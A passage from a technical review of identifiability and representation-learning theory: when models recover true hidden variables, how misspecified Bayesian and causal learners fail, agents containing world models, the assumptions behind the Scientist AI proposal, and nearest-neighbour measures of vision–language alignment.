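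Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to those earlier layers. If two networks compute the same outputs, and the rest of each network nearly preserves the distances between a layer's vectors when mapping them to outputs, then the two networks' vectors at that layer nearly match up to rotation, reflection and shift. If the distortion is at most a factor of $1+L$, the permitted mismatch is proportional to $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$. This shrinks slowly as the distortion falls. A distortion of 10% gives 0.46 and a distortion of 1% still gives 0.14, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the data and the size of the vectors. They say the distortion is hard to measure in real networks, although several common training techniques are known to reduce it.

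### When a model must match the world

To show that models that agree with each other have also recovered the true hidden variables, a theorem has to assume something about how the data were generated. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) make such assumptions in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* for contrastive learners, which distinguish pairs that belong together from random pairs.

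In the three-dimensional case, Zimmermann and colleagues assume that every possible scene is a point on a globe and that all points are equally likely. Each scene is paired with a nearby one, drawn from a round cloud whose size and shape are the same everywhere (a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere). An unknown function turns each point into a picture, and no two points give the same picture. They prove that, under these assumptions, a flexible enough network recovers the points up to rotation, reflection and scale if it reaches the exact minimum of the contrastive objective with unlimited negative examples.

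The proof first shows that, with unlimited negative examples, the objective measures the gap between the true distribution of partners and the one that the network's vectors imply. At the minimum the two distributions are equal, so the inner product of any two learned vectors is a fixed multiple of the inner product of the two true positions. The map from true positions to learned vectors therefore preserves all inner products up to scale, so it can only rotate, reflect and rescale the positions.

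This result fills a gap in Huh and colleagues' derivation, which ends with vectors whose inner products reproduce the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of events. On the globe, the PMI of two scenes with positions $z$ and $\tilde z$ is

$$\log\frac{p(\tilde z\mid z)}{p(\tilde z)}=\kappa\, z\cdot\tilde z+\text{constant},$$

where $\kappa$ is larger the tighter the cloud. The co-occurrence table then contains the geometry of the hidden variables, because the assumptions have made nearness in the world and co-occurrence in the data the same thing. In a world where the clouds are long and thin, or larger in some places than in others, the learner would still reproduce the table as well as it could, but the result might be a distorted map. Zimmermann and colleagues derive other objectives for other cloud shapes, but whoever chooses the objective has to know the shape. Nelson and colleagues point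 out that nobody can check it without access to the true hidden variables.

The requirement that no two scenes give the same picture is also strong, because a photograph of a closed cupboard looks the same whatever is inside. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments, however, recovery often worked even when they severely violated the assumptions about the distributions, so the conditions are sufficient but possibly far from necessary.

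Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary classification. In their model, each class has a centre on the sphere and its members scatter around the centre in the same round cloud. If $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the centres of two equally common classes, the true log odds for an item at position $z$ are

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid z)}{p(b\mid z)}=\kappa\,(v_a-v_b)\cdot z.$$

The true log odds are linear in the hidden variables $z$. Roeder and colleagues showed that a classifier's last representation is linear in its own log odds. A perfect classifier's log odds are the true ones, so its representation is linear in $z$, and a linear probe can read out the hidden variables.

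Reizinger and colleagues describe the task as almost arbitrary, since the labels don't have to name the hidden variables. But there must be many centres, spread out in every direction. For example, if all the centres had the same brightness, it would cancel in $v_a-v_b$. The log odds would then not depend on brightness, and the classifier would not need to represent it.

On artificial data that met all the assumptions, with 100 classes and five hidden variables, a linear map from the representation explained 99.8% of the variation in the true variables. This fell to 97.2% with ten hidden variables, 82.1% with twenty, and 65.5% with five variables and very tight clouds. Under the theorem, the figure should be 100% in all these cases, so the shortfall comes from finite data and imperfect training. When the clouds deliberately violated the theorem's assumption about their distribution, the scores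 stayed within the same range, at 99.6% for normal scatter and 85.4% for a more sharply peaked distribution.

Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to name the kind of object in small rendered scenes. In one data set, a linear readout of the object's size had a correlation of 0.99 with the true size when taken from the network's representation, compared with 0.21 from the raw pixels. The results were weaker on photographs of a real robot arm holding objects, where the correlation for vertical position was 0.71 from the representation and 0.44 from the pixels. On ordinary photographs, a readout could often predict properties that human annotators had marked, but Reizinger and colleagues doubt that these properties are the true hidden variables.

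Recovery up to a linear transformation can still leave the disc's size and brightness mixed, as in the 45-degree example. A probe can undo the mixing if someone supplies the true values. When the hidden variables are independent and do not follow the bell curve, a wrong rotation can be detected without those values, as with the square and the diamond. The classical method of independent component analysis searches for the correct rotation. Nelson and colleagues prove that this method still works when a representation is only nearly identifiable.

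Concluding that the separated variables are the true ones requires a further assumption, that the process turning hidden variables into observations distorts distances only a little. When applied to a large network trained to fill in missing parts of microscope images of cells, the method separated biological differences from differences between laboratory batches, and the network then generalised substantially better. This is a useful result on real data, although the true hidden variables of a cell remain unknown.

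### Hidden variables that every full explanation contains

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different hidden variables. The paper makes no assumption about clouds or spheres, but it requires each agent's variable to mediate between the observations, meaning that once the variable's value is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob has chosen.

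When each coin is tossed only twice, Alice can't be sure that Bob's coin determines hers. Suppose she believes in the bag of 20% and 80% coins, while Bob believes in the bag of 72.5% and 10% coins that gives every pair of tosses the same probability. Both predict the pairs correctly, and in both accounts the two tosses are independent given the coin, but Bob's coin does not determine Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's guarantee holds exactly when her variable is also redundant, meaning that $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it alone. They call a variable that both mediates and is redundant a natural latent. Redundancy is sufficient because anything each observation reveals on its own is information they share, and all shared information has to pass through Bob's variable. It is necessary because $X_1$ itself trivially mediates, so Bob may choose it as his hidden variable, and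 Alice's guarantee then fails if $X_1$ does not determine her variable. The same argument applies to $X_2$.

A single toss never determines which coin was used. But if the same coin is tossed 2,000 times and each observation is half of the tosses, the 20% coin gives about 200 heads in each half and the 80% coin about 800. One can almost certainly identify the coin from either half, so the choice of coin is very nearly a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. One can measure it precisely from any chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are almost independent.

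The theorem tolerates small violations of its conditions. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Each batch leaves at most about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, and the theorem implies that the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

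The theorem is about two agents, but the proof doesn't require Bob to be one. If the world's real hidden variable mediates between the two observations, it can take Bob's place. A natural latent in a model that predicts those observations perfectly must then be a function of the real variable. This result connects prediction to truth with unusually weak assumptions about the process, but it establishes less than the theorems about spheres. Many pairs of observations have no interesting natural latent. A function of the real variable may also leave out most of its detail, as temperature leaves out the positions of the molecules. And a network may predict perfectly without representing the natural latent in any readable form. Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems with limited internal bandwidth will tend to represent it, because every other mediator contains at least as much information,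 but this is an intuition they have not proved.

### Predictions that almost match

Roeder and colleagues' theorem applies only to two models that make exactly the same predictions, which two separately trained networks never do. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that even an arbitrarily small KL divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee that their representations are nearly equal.

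Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions. The label vectors $g(y)$ lie around a circle of radius $\rho$, and each input's vector $f(x)$ is closer in direction to its correct label's vector than to any other label's. The inputs then form clusters around the circle, perhaps with cats between dogs and horses. Shuffling the label vectors and moving each cluster with its label gives another model, in which cats might be between ships and trucks. For some shuffles, no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other.

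Both models give the highest probability to the correct label. As $\rho$ grows, that probability approaches 1 in both, and the KL divergence between them approaches zero, while the vectors $f(x)$ don't move at all. Nielsen and colleagues calculated the values for one such pair of models:

| Length of label vectors, ρ | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
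| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

This does not contradict the theorem for equal predictions, because the two models' log odds differ greatly. The KL divergence is still small because it weights each label by its probability. Suppose one model gives a picture of a cat a one in a million probability of being "dog" and a one in a billion probability of being "ship", and the other model swaps these two probabilities. Their log odds of dog against cat differ by about 6.9, as do their log odds of ship against cat, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.000007. The geometry of the representation depends on how the model ranks answers with almost no probability, and ordinary training does very little to make that ranking correct.

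So when each input has a single correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training score and still have unrelated representations. This does not show that training produces such pairs. Nielsen and colleagues looked for the effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, that represented each image with two numbers. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one training run and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their representations had a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

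The shuffled clusters resemble the construction, but the two networks' predictions were not nearly equal. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, and a test loss near 1.2 is well short of perfect (random guessing among ten categories gives 2.3). The experiment shows that equally good networks can arrange their categories differently. Representing ten categories in two dimensions probably encourages this, because each cluster on a ring can have only two neighbours.

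*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a similar failure for natural latents. Alice is almost certain that a channel copies a million-bit message faithfully, and Bob is almost certain that its output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's account a probability of about $2^{-50}$, or one in a quadrillion. The KL divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with the million bits in the message. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message, and Bob's is empty. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls this the main remaining loophole in the theory, but adds that the agents could in principle settle the disagreement by experiment, because they predict different things. Here, testing the channel with a single message would almost certainly be enough. In the construction with shuffled labels, the predictions differ on outcomes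 so rare that an enormous sample might not contain one.

Other measures of closeness do guarantee similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that compares how the two models' log probabilities vary across inputs, rescales them, and takes the largest discrepancy over almost all labels. A rare label therefore counts as much as a common one. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, a corresponding measure of dissimilarity between representations of $M$ numbers is at most $2M\epsilon$. Since that measure doesn't normally exceed 1, the guarantee is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$. For the two image networks, the distance was about 1.55, well above the limit of 0.25. For a representation of 1,000 numbers, the limit would be 0.0005.

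In the same study, Nielsen and colleagues trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, to label points on a plane, and kept those that were more than 90% accurate. As width increased, the distances between the networks' predictions became smaller on average and varied less, and the networks' representations became more similar. This agrees with Roeder and colleagues' results and with Huh and colleagues' expectations about size. The mathematics of near-equal predictions doesn't explain the trend, so the likely cause is the inductive bias of wide networks. However, the study tested this only on a very small task.

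A follow-up replaces the rescaled distance with a simpler one. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare logits, the scores that a network computes just before it turns them into probabilities. They prove that if the average squared difference between two models' logits is small enough, their representations are nearly the same up to a linear transformation. If both models give every label at least some minimum probability $\tau$, KL divergence also bounds this difference (a weaker bound holds if only one of them does):

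$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,D_{KL}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor in front of the KL divergence about 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.0001 then allows an average squared logit difference of more than 2,000. Nielsen and colleagues also show that no proof could improve the bound much.

This weakness matters in practice because developers often train a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher" by minimising the KL divergence between their predictions. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments on images, students trained this way could imitate the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher's representation. Students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved these concepts much better.

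For some world models, nearly optimal training does guarantee nearly correct hidden variables. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a joint-embedding predictive architecture in a world whose hidden states follow a normal distribution. The training objective compares vectors directly, so a disagreement cannot hide behind a negligible probability. Let $\rho$ now be the correlation between the hidden states in a training pair, and let $\delta$ be the amount by which the network misses the best possible value of its objective. If the learned vectors have unit variance and uncorrelated coordinates, their total squared error as a copy of the true hidden state, after the best rotation, is at most

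$$D+D^2,\qquad D=\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

If the paired states have a correlation of 0.9 and the shortfall is 0.01, the error is at most 0.06, where each hidden variable has variance 1. With a correlation of 0.99, the same shortfall allows an error of up to 0.76, because the state changes so slowly that a distorted version of it is almost as easy to predict as the state itself.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) proves a related bound for models that also receive actions, in a world where the expected next state is a linear function of the current state and action. The bound separates the error in encoding the current state from the error in predicting the next one. It is an average over the states and actions in the collected data, so it does not cover actions absent from that data.

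Both bounds assume that the world has the stated form. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) examines learners whose assumptions about the hidden structure are somewhat wrong. Recovery remains exact, up to the allowed transformations, as long as the resulting disturbance stays below a threshold. Beyond it, the theory guarantees only approximate recovery.

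## Wrong assumptions and passive data in Bayesian and causal learning

Most theorems on recovering hidden variables assume that the world has a particular form. Bayesian statistics shows what can happen when such an assumption is false. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of candidate explanations and gives each a prior probability. After every observation, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that the candidate assigned to that observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These updated probabilities form the posterior, which becomes concentrated on the candidates that keep assigning high probabilities to what happens.

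If the true data-generating process is on the list, the posterior normally converges on it, or on candidates that make the same predictions. Under misspecification the true process is missing from the list, yet the learner usually still becomes certain of something. Take two candidates $a$ and $b$, which assign probabilities $q_a(x)$ and $q_b(x)$, and independent observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from the true distribution $p$. The posterior odds satisfy

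$$\log\frac{P(a\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(b\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{q_a(x_i)}{q_b(x_i)}.$$

As $n$ grows, the average term in the sum approaches $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_b)-D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_a)$, so the odds grow exponentially in favour of the candidate with the smaller KL divergence from the truth. Berk proved a general result of this kind in 1966, and White proved a counterpart in 1982 for learners that pick the best-fitting candidate. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in 2012 that in many standard models the posterior narrows to a bell curve around the closest candidate, whose width is generally a poor measure of the real uncertainty.

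The closest candidate can have the wrong hidden structure. Suppose each coin drawn from the earlier bag of 20% and 80% coins is tossed twice, and the learner considers only two explanations: a single fair coin, and a bag of 5% and 95% coins. The second is wrong only about the coins' exact biases, but it gives a mixed pair (one head and one tail) a probability of 9.5%, while mixed pairs come up 32% of the time. Its KL divergence from the truth is 0.28 bits per pair, against 0.096 for the fair coin. After 1,000 pairs, the odds in favour of the fair coin are typically around $2^{185}$ to one. The learner is then almost certain that there is no bag, and more data will make it more certain.

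The learner's calculation is correct, since the fair coin does predict better than the only alternative. KL divergence ranks candidates by their predictions, so a candidate with the right kind of hidden structure but the wrong parameter values can rank below one with no hidden structure. This case is easy to fix, because a learner that also considered other biases would soon find the true bag.

### Counting clusters with the wrong shape

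The remedy does not always work. To estimate how many types of cell a tissue contains, biologists commonly fit a finite mixture model. This treats each measurement as coming from one of $k$ clusters, usually bell-shaped, and learns the position, width and share of each cluster. A Bayesian version also puts a prior on $k$ that allows every positive whole number. Nobile proved in 1994 that the posterior converges on the true number of clusters if the real clusters have exactly the assumed shape.

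Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that if the assumed shape of the clusters is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any fixed number of clusters, including the true number, goes to zero as the data grow. Their theorem requires that finite mixtures of the assumed clusters can approximate the true distribution arbitrarily closely, plus mild technical conditions that bell curves satisfy.

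The proof has two steps. First, mixtures of the assumed shape can come arbitrarily close to the true distribution, so the posterior concentrates on mixtures closer and closer to it as data accumulate. Second, for any given $k$, all mixtures of at most $k$ clusters stay at least some minimum distance from the true distribution, so their total posterior probability goes to zero.

A single cluster with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, shows how this happens. The closest bell curve has a KL divergence of about 0.10 bits per data point, so 10,000 points provide roughly 1,000 bits of evidence against it. A narrow bell curve on top of a wide one fits better, and three fit better still, but no finite number fits exactly. The gain in fit from an extra cluster grows in proportion to the number of data points, while the posterior's penalty for it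 grows only about as fast as the logarithm of that number, so with enough data the posterior favors adding another cluster. Unlike in the coin example, the learner can't settle on a closest candidate, because a mixture with more clusters can always come closer.

So the learner's predictions converge on the true distribution while its account of the hidden structure moves away from the truth. Cai and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data sets of 50 to 10,000 points. With bell-curve clusters, the posterior settled on the correct number of clusters, one or two. It kept moving to larger numbers with Laplace clusters, and also when 99% of the points came from two bell curves and only 1% from a Laplace distribution.

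The same pattern appeared in real data. Cai and colleagues fitted bell-curve clusters to 3,008 mouse brain cells, each described by 558 measurements of gene activity. With a sample of 100 cells, the posterior captured the accepted number of cell types, but with larger samples it shifted to higher numbers. The same happened with 203 samples of human lung tissue. The posterior can look settled at any one sample size, so a scientist with a single data set would see no sign of the problem.

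The number of clusters is a strict test. A posterior that adds a tiny third cluster to cover a few stray points counts as wrong, even if it describes the two real clusters well. The theorem also concerns the limit of infinite data, and Cai and colleagues allow that the count may still be useful for a finite sample if the analyst takes the sample's size into account.

Capping the number of clusters typically makes the posterior concentrate at the cap. Richer model classes also offer limited help, since giving each cluster a more flexible shape does not stop the divergence unless the true shape is among those allowed. Allowing any shape removes the misspecification, but it also makes the number of clusters unidentifiable, because a single cluster can then fit every data set.

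### Allowing every computable explanation

The richest class that theorists commonly consider contains every process that a computer program could generate. In Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, a Bayesian learner considers all of these processes and gives those with shorter programs a higher prior probability. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) restates the main guarantee that, in any computable environment $\mu$, the learner's total expected squared prediction error over all time is at most a constant multiple of $K(\mu)$, the length of the shortest program that generates $\mu$. Because this total is finite even over an endless sequence, the learner must eventually predict almost perfectly.

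As long as the world is computable, this learner cannot be misspecified, but the guarantee covers only predictions. In the first version of the coin example, where someone draws a new coin for every toss, the bag and the single fair coin give every sequence the same probability, so their posterior odds always equal their prior odds. The single coin presumably has the shorter program, so the learner always favours it by the same factor, whether or not there is a bag.

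The other price is computation, since no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* gives an error bound for a learned predictor that only approximates the ideal one:

$$O\!\left(\log\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right),$$

where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment and $\eta$ is the approximation error. The ideal learner has only the first term. For an environment whose shortest program has 100 bits, $w_\mu$ is about $2^{-100}$, so the first term is a modest number and the second is $\eta$ multiplied by about $10^{30}$. This is an upper limit, and real approximations may do far better. Still, it offers no reassurance about complicated environments unless the approximation is fantastically good.

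### Three causal stories behind one correlation

A learner can also be unable to identify the true process even when it is among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose $X$ is how much a person exercises and $Y$ is how well they sleep, each measured in standard deviations from the average, and the two follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.8. Any of three processes could produce this distribution. Exercise might improve sleep, so that $Y=0.8X+0.6E$, where $E$ is independent noise with variance 1. Sleep might make people exercise, so that $X=0.8Y+0.6E$. Or a third factor $Z$, such as free time, might increase both, so that $X=\sqrt{0.8}\,Z+\sqrt{0.2}\,E_1$ and $Y=\sqrt{0.8}\,Z+\sqrt{0.2}\,E_2$.

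In all three cases $X$ and $Y$ have variance 1 and covariance 0.8, and these numbers determine the whole joint distribution. The three stories therefore make identical predictions about people whom nobody interferes with. They differ once someone sets one of the variables by decree:

| Story | Average $Y$ among people seen to have $X=1$ | Average $Y$ after setting $X$ to 1 | Average $X$ after setting $Y$ to 1 |
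|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ causes $Y$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| $Y$ causes $X$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| $Z$ causes both | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A Bayesian who starts by giving each story a probability of one third will still do so after a billion passive observations. Asked for the average $Y$ after someone sets $X$ to 1, this learner will answer 0.8/3, or about 0.27, a value that none of the stories predicts. This answer correctly reflects the learner's uncertainty, but no amount of passive data will reduce that uncertainty. A learner that considers only the first story will answer 0.8 with full confidence, and its KL divergence on passive data will be zero even if the story is false. Two experiments, one that sets $X$ and one that sets $Y$, would show which story is true.

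The causal hierarchy theorem (Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard, 2022) shows that this situation is typical. It places questions about observations on the first level, interventions on the second, and what would have happened otherwise on the third. In their summary of the theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) write that someone who could answer every question on the first level would almost always be unable to answer all the questions on the second. "Almost always" here means that the exceptions make up a vanishing share of all possible causal models. There is a similar gap between the second level and the third.

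The theorem allows passive data to answer some causal questions, and further assumptions to answer the rest. If the exercise always comes before the sleep, the timing rules out the second story. Assumptions about noise can also help. When an effect is a curved function of its cause plus independent noise, the cause usually can't be written as a function of the effect plus independent noise, and this asymmetry reveals which variable is the cause. But the observed distribution of $X$ and $Y$ doesn't guarantee that such an assumption holds, so the assumption has to come from knowledge of the domain or from the learner's inductive bias.

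### What a sufficiently capable agent must have learned

One reply to this pessimism is that some AI systems cope well with new situations. If doing so requires a causal model, these systems must have one.

Richens and Everitt prove a theorem about an agent that sees some features of its environment, makes a decision and receives a payoff. The agent's regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible average. The environment then changes through an intervention on one of its variables, such as fixing the variable's value or shifting it by a constant, or through a random choice among several such interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. If it has zero regret under all these changes, then for almost all such decision problems its decisions determine the complete causal graph of the variables that affect the payoff, and all the probabilities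 in that graph. If its regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors shrink in proportion to the regret.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent has to bet, without looking, on whether a lawn is wet. It is told that someone turned on the sprinkler with probability $q$ and otherwise dried the lawn. If the sprinkler wets the lawn 80% of the time, the chance of a wet lawn is $0.8q$, so a good agent switches from "dry" to "wet" at $q=0.625$. An observer who sees only the bets can find this switching point and compute 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, the strength of the causal link. The observer can recover the rest of the graph from other mixtures of interventions.

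Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on the new patients, so to make good decisions about them, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that made decisions as good as the doctor's across enough such changes would need the same knowledge.

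A second theorem concerns agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume that the agent sees the full state of the environment and can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, with a chance of success at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They show how to estimate, from the agent's choices alone, the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

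$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The agent again faces a choice. If it must try the action 20 times, for example, its first move commits it either to seeing the chosen outcome at most $k$ times or to seeing it more than $k$ times. If the agent chooses "more" at $k=6$ and "at most" at $k=7$, the outcome's probability is about 7/20, or 0.35.

For an agent that handles 51-step goals with $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.02 for a probability of 0.01. The second bound is twice the probability itself, so such an agent may have learned almost nothing about rare events. If an agent's goal depends only on the immediate result of its next action, even perfect choices reveal nothing about these probabilities. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that world models become necessary only for goals with several steps.

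This second theorem requires less causal knowledge than the first. If exercise and sleep are both part of the state at the same moment, an agent can achieve every goal if it knows how its actions change the two together, even if it doesn't know whether one causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

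Hidden variables weaken the result further. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. But the goals in this version refer to the true hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent need not know the underlying world. In the extreme case where all states look alike, knowledge of the states would not help it.

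All these results also assume that someone tells the agent which task or environment it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. If two environments require different actions in the same visible situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must store something different in memory in each. This difference alone is not enough to reconstruct how either environment works. For that, Yamin and colleagues also have to assume that the memory contains enough to predict the value of a range of specially chosen test goals. Two environments that call for the same actions can remain indistinguishable to the agent, even if their hidden workings differ greatly.

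### From competence back to training

The theorems show that an agent that copes with enough changes has the causal model. They do not establish whether training on prediction produces such an agent, and Richens and Everitt state that it remains impossible to learn a causal model that cannot be identified from the training data.

Combined with the pessimists' result, their theorem implies a limit on competence. Suppose a network has perfectly learned the joint distribution of exercise and sleep from passive data alone. If some training method could turn this knowledge into low regret under every intervention, an observer could infer the causal direction from the resulting agent. But the data do not contain the causal direction, so no method can do this without an assumption from outside the data. A network may still happen to have the right inductive bias to do well under interventions, but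 its training loss does not show whether it has that bias.

Ordinary training also tests much less than the theorems require. Predictive loss measures performance on data from the training source. Varied data broaden that test somewhat, but Richens and Everitt assume an agent that makes good decisions under interventions on every variable in the environment. They expect an agent that can handle fewer of these changes to have less complete causal knowledge.

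Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, and recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. But the conditions were favourable because the training data came from randomly chosen actions. This amounts to a large randomised experiment on the environment, and passive observation does not provide data like that.

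Language models get some interventional data second-hand, because text contains reports of drug trials, engineering tests and failed recipes. Suppose that thousands of documents describe trials in which researchers assigned people to exercise one standard deviation more than average. If exercise improves sleep, the average reported improvement will be about 0.8. If free time causes both exercise and better sleep, it will be about zero. The two explanations predict different text, so a model trained only to predict text can tell them apart. The causal hierarchy theorem still holds, but the observed data now include records of interventions.

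This reply is good and probably explains much of what language models get right about causes, but it depends on reports matching events. The same documents could come from a world where exercise improves sleep or from one where it doesn't but everyone who runs a trial misreports the result. People reasonably dismiss the second possibility most of the time. Doing so is still an assumption about the world, though a much weaker one than assuming the causal graph. Text also can't include results from experiments that nobody has done, so it helps least with interventions on hidden variables that scientists have not yet discovered. A model trained only on protein sequences or planetary positions has no reports to learn from.

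### What the Scientist AI proposal assumes

The proposed Scientist AI combines a Bayesian learner with causal models. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out the original plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system's world model proposes causal theories and weights them by posterior probability. A theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to write it down. The inference machine is a neural network that answers questions by approximating the average of the theories' answers.

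This averaging addresses a weakness of ordinary training. A network trained only to maximise predictive fit can commit to one of the three causal stories and score as well as if it had hedged between them. An ideal Scientist AI would assign some probability to all three, so if one of them implied that an action was dangerous, the system would report some probability of harm.

According to the 2025 plan, the inference machine converges to the correct probabilities as computing power grows, because it can train on unlimited synthetic data from the world model. These probabilities are correct only relative to the world model. More computation brings the network closer to the posterior but does not help distinguish theories that fit the real data equally well. If one such theory is ten bits shorter than another, the prior makes it 1,024 times as probable, and more data of the same kind does not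 change that ratio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts that the world model will need relatively little real data, and gives the example of physical laws, which a small number of well-chosen experiments could in principle determine. A passive data set may not contain such experiments.

Finite computing power also limits the search for theories. The 2025 paper compares this search to finding every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter, since the system can check how good a theory is but cannot tell what it has missed. Supplying all existing scientific theories as candidates would help, but would not guarantee that the system finds better ones. Limited computation also shifts the posterior towards theories that need less computation to use. For large molecules, the system would give more weight to the approximations of chemistry than to the equations of quantum physics,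 because it could not calculate what the equations predict. This is sensible for making predictions, but it means that the favoured theory depends partly on the available computing power. Researchers have so far tested the underlying methods only on short theories in narrow domains.

A later version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), makes the assumptions explicit. It requires at least one of the candidate causal models to be correct, which rules out misspecification by assumption. The paper defends this requirement by arguing that candidates can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which can express every known scientific model. The requirement is plausible for this unlimited class, for the same reason that Solomonoff induction has no misspecification in a computable world, but a practical system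 will search only part of the class.

They also require the data to be informative, meaning that as the data set grows, it must eventually provide as much information about the causal model as all the observable variables together could. Data can meet this condition and still leave the posterior divided. If nobody ever sets exercise or sleep and records the result, the observable variables cannot distinguish the three stories. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their framework contains causal models that no one can tell apart, and give the harmless example of whether a mass in kilograms causes the mass in pounds or the reverse.

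Another assumption is that causal mechanisms stay the same over time, so that what the system learns about past events applies to future ones. Bengio and colleagues also assume that, with enough computation for training, the predictor comes arbitrarily close to the posterior on almost all the questions it will receive in use, and they derive their accuracy results from this.

The way Bengio and colleagues treat text is relevant to misreported experiments. Their system would record most sentences as "this source claimed that..." and treat the truth of the claim as a hidden variable. It would accept direct measurements, including data from medical studies and replicated experiments, as facts. Bengio and colleagues expect the posterior to favour causal models in which facts about the world explain what people write, because a single fact, such as a property of a compound, can account for many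 documents. They present this as a premise for experiments to test. They also distinguish the posterior from the truth throughout. The posterior can be wrong if the candidates, the data or the prior are inadequate, and their theorems do not establish whether a given data set contains enough information for the posterior to reflect a particular danger.

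## Measured agreement between vision and language models

Several groups have measured how similar real networks have become, which theorems about ideal learners do not establish. They mostly compared models trained on images with models trained on text. Agreement between an image model and a text model is more striking than agreement between two image models, because two image models share a medium and often training data and methods too.

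### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues use the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Take a collection of $n$ photographs, each with a caption. A vision model encodes the photographs and a language model encodes the captions. For item $i$, let $N_V(i)$ be the $k$ other items whose photographs are closest to its own in the vision model, and let $N_L(i)$ be the $k$ other items whose captions are closest to its own in the language model. The score is

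$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_V(i)\cap N_L(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose the collection has ten items, $k$ is 3, and one photograph shows a lighthouse at the mouth of a harbour. The vision model's three nearest photographs might show another lighthouse, a church tower and a factory chimney, all tall and thin. The language model's three nearest captions might describe the other lighthouse, a fishing boat and a quay. The models share one of three neighbours, so this item scores 1/3. The collection's score is the average over all ten items.

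An agreement of one third is exactly the level expected by chance here. There are only nine other items, so two random sets of three share 3 × 3/9 = 1 item on average. In general, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$, which is about 0.01 for 1,024 items and $k=10$.

The score ignores the order of the neighbours, their distances and everything outside the nearest $k$. Global measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare the similarity of every pair of items in one model with that in the other, including pairs of unrelated items.

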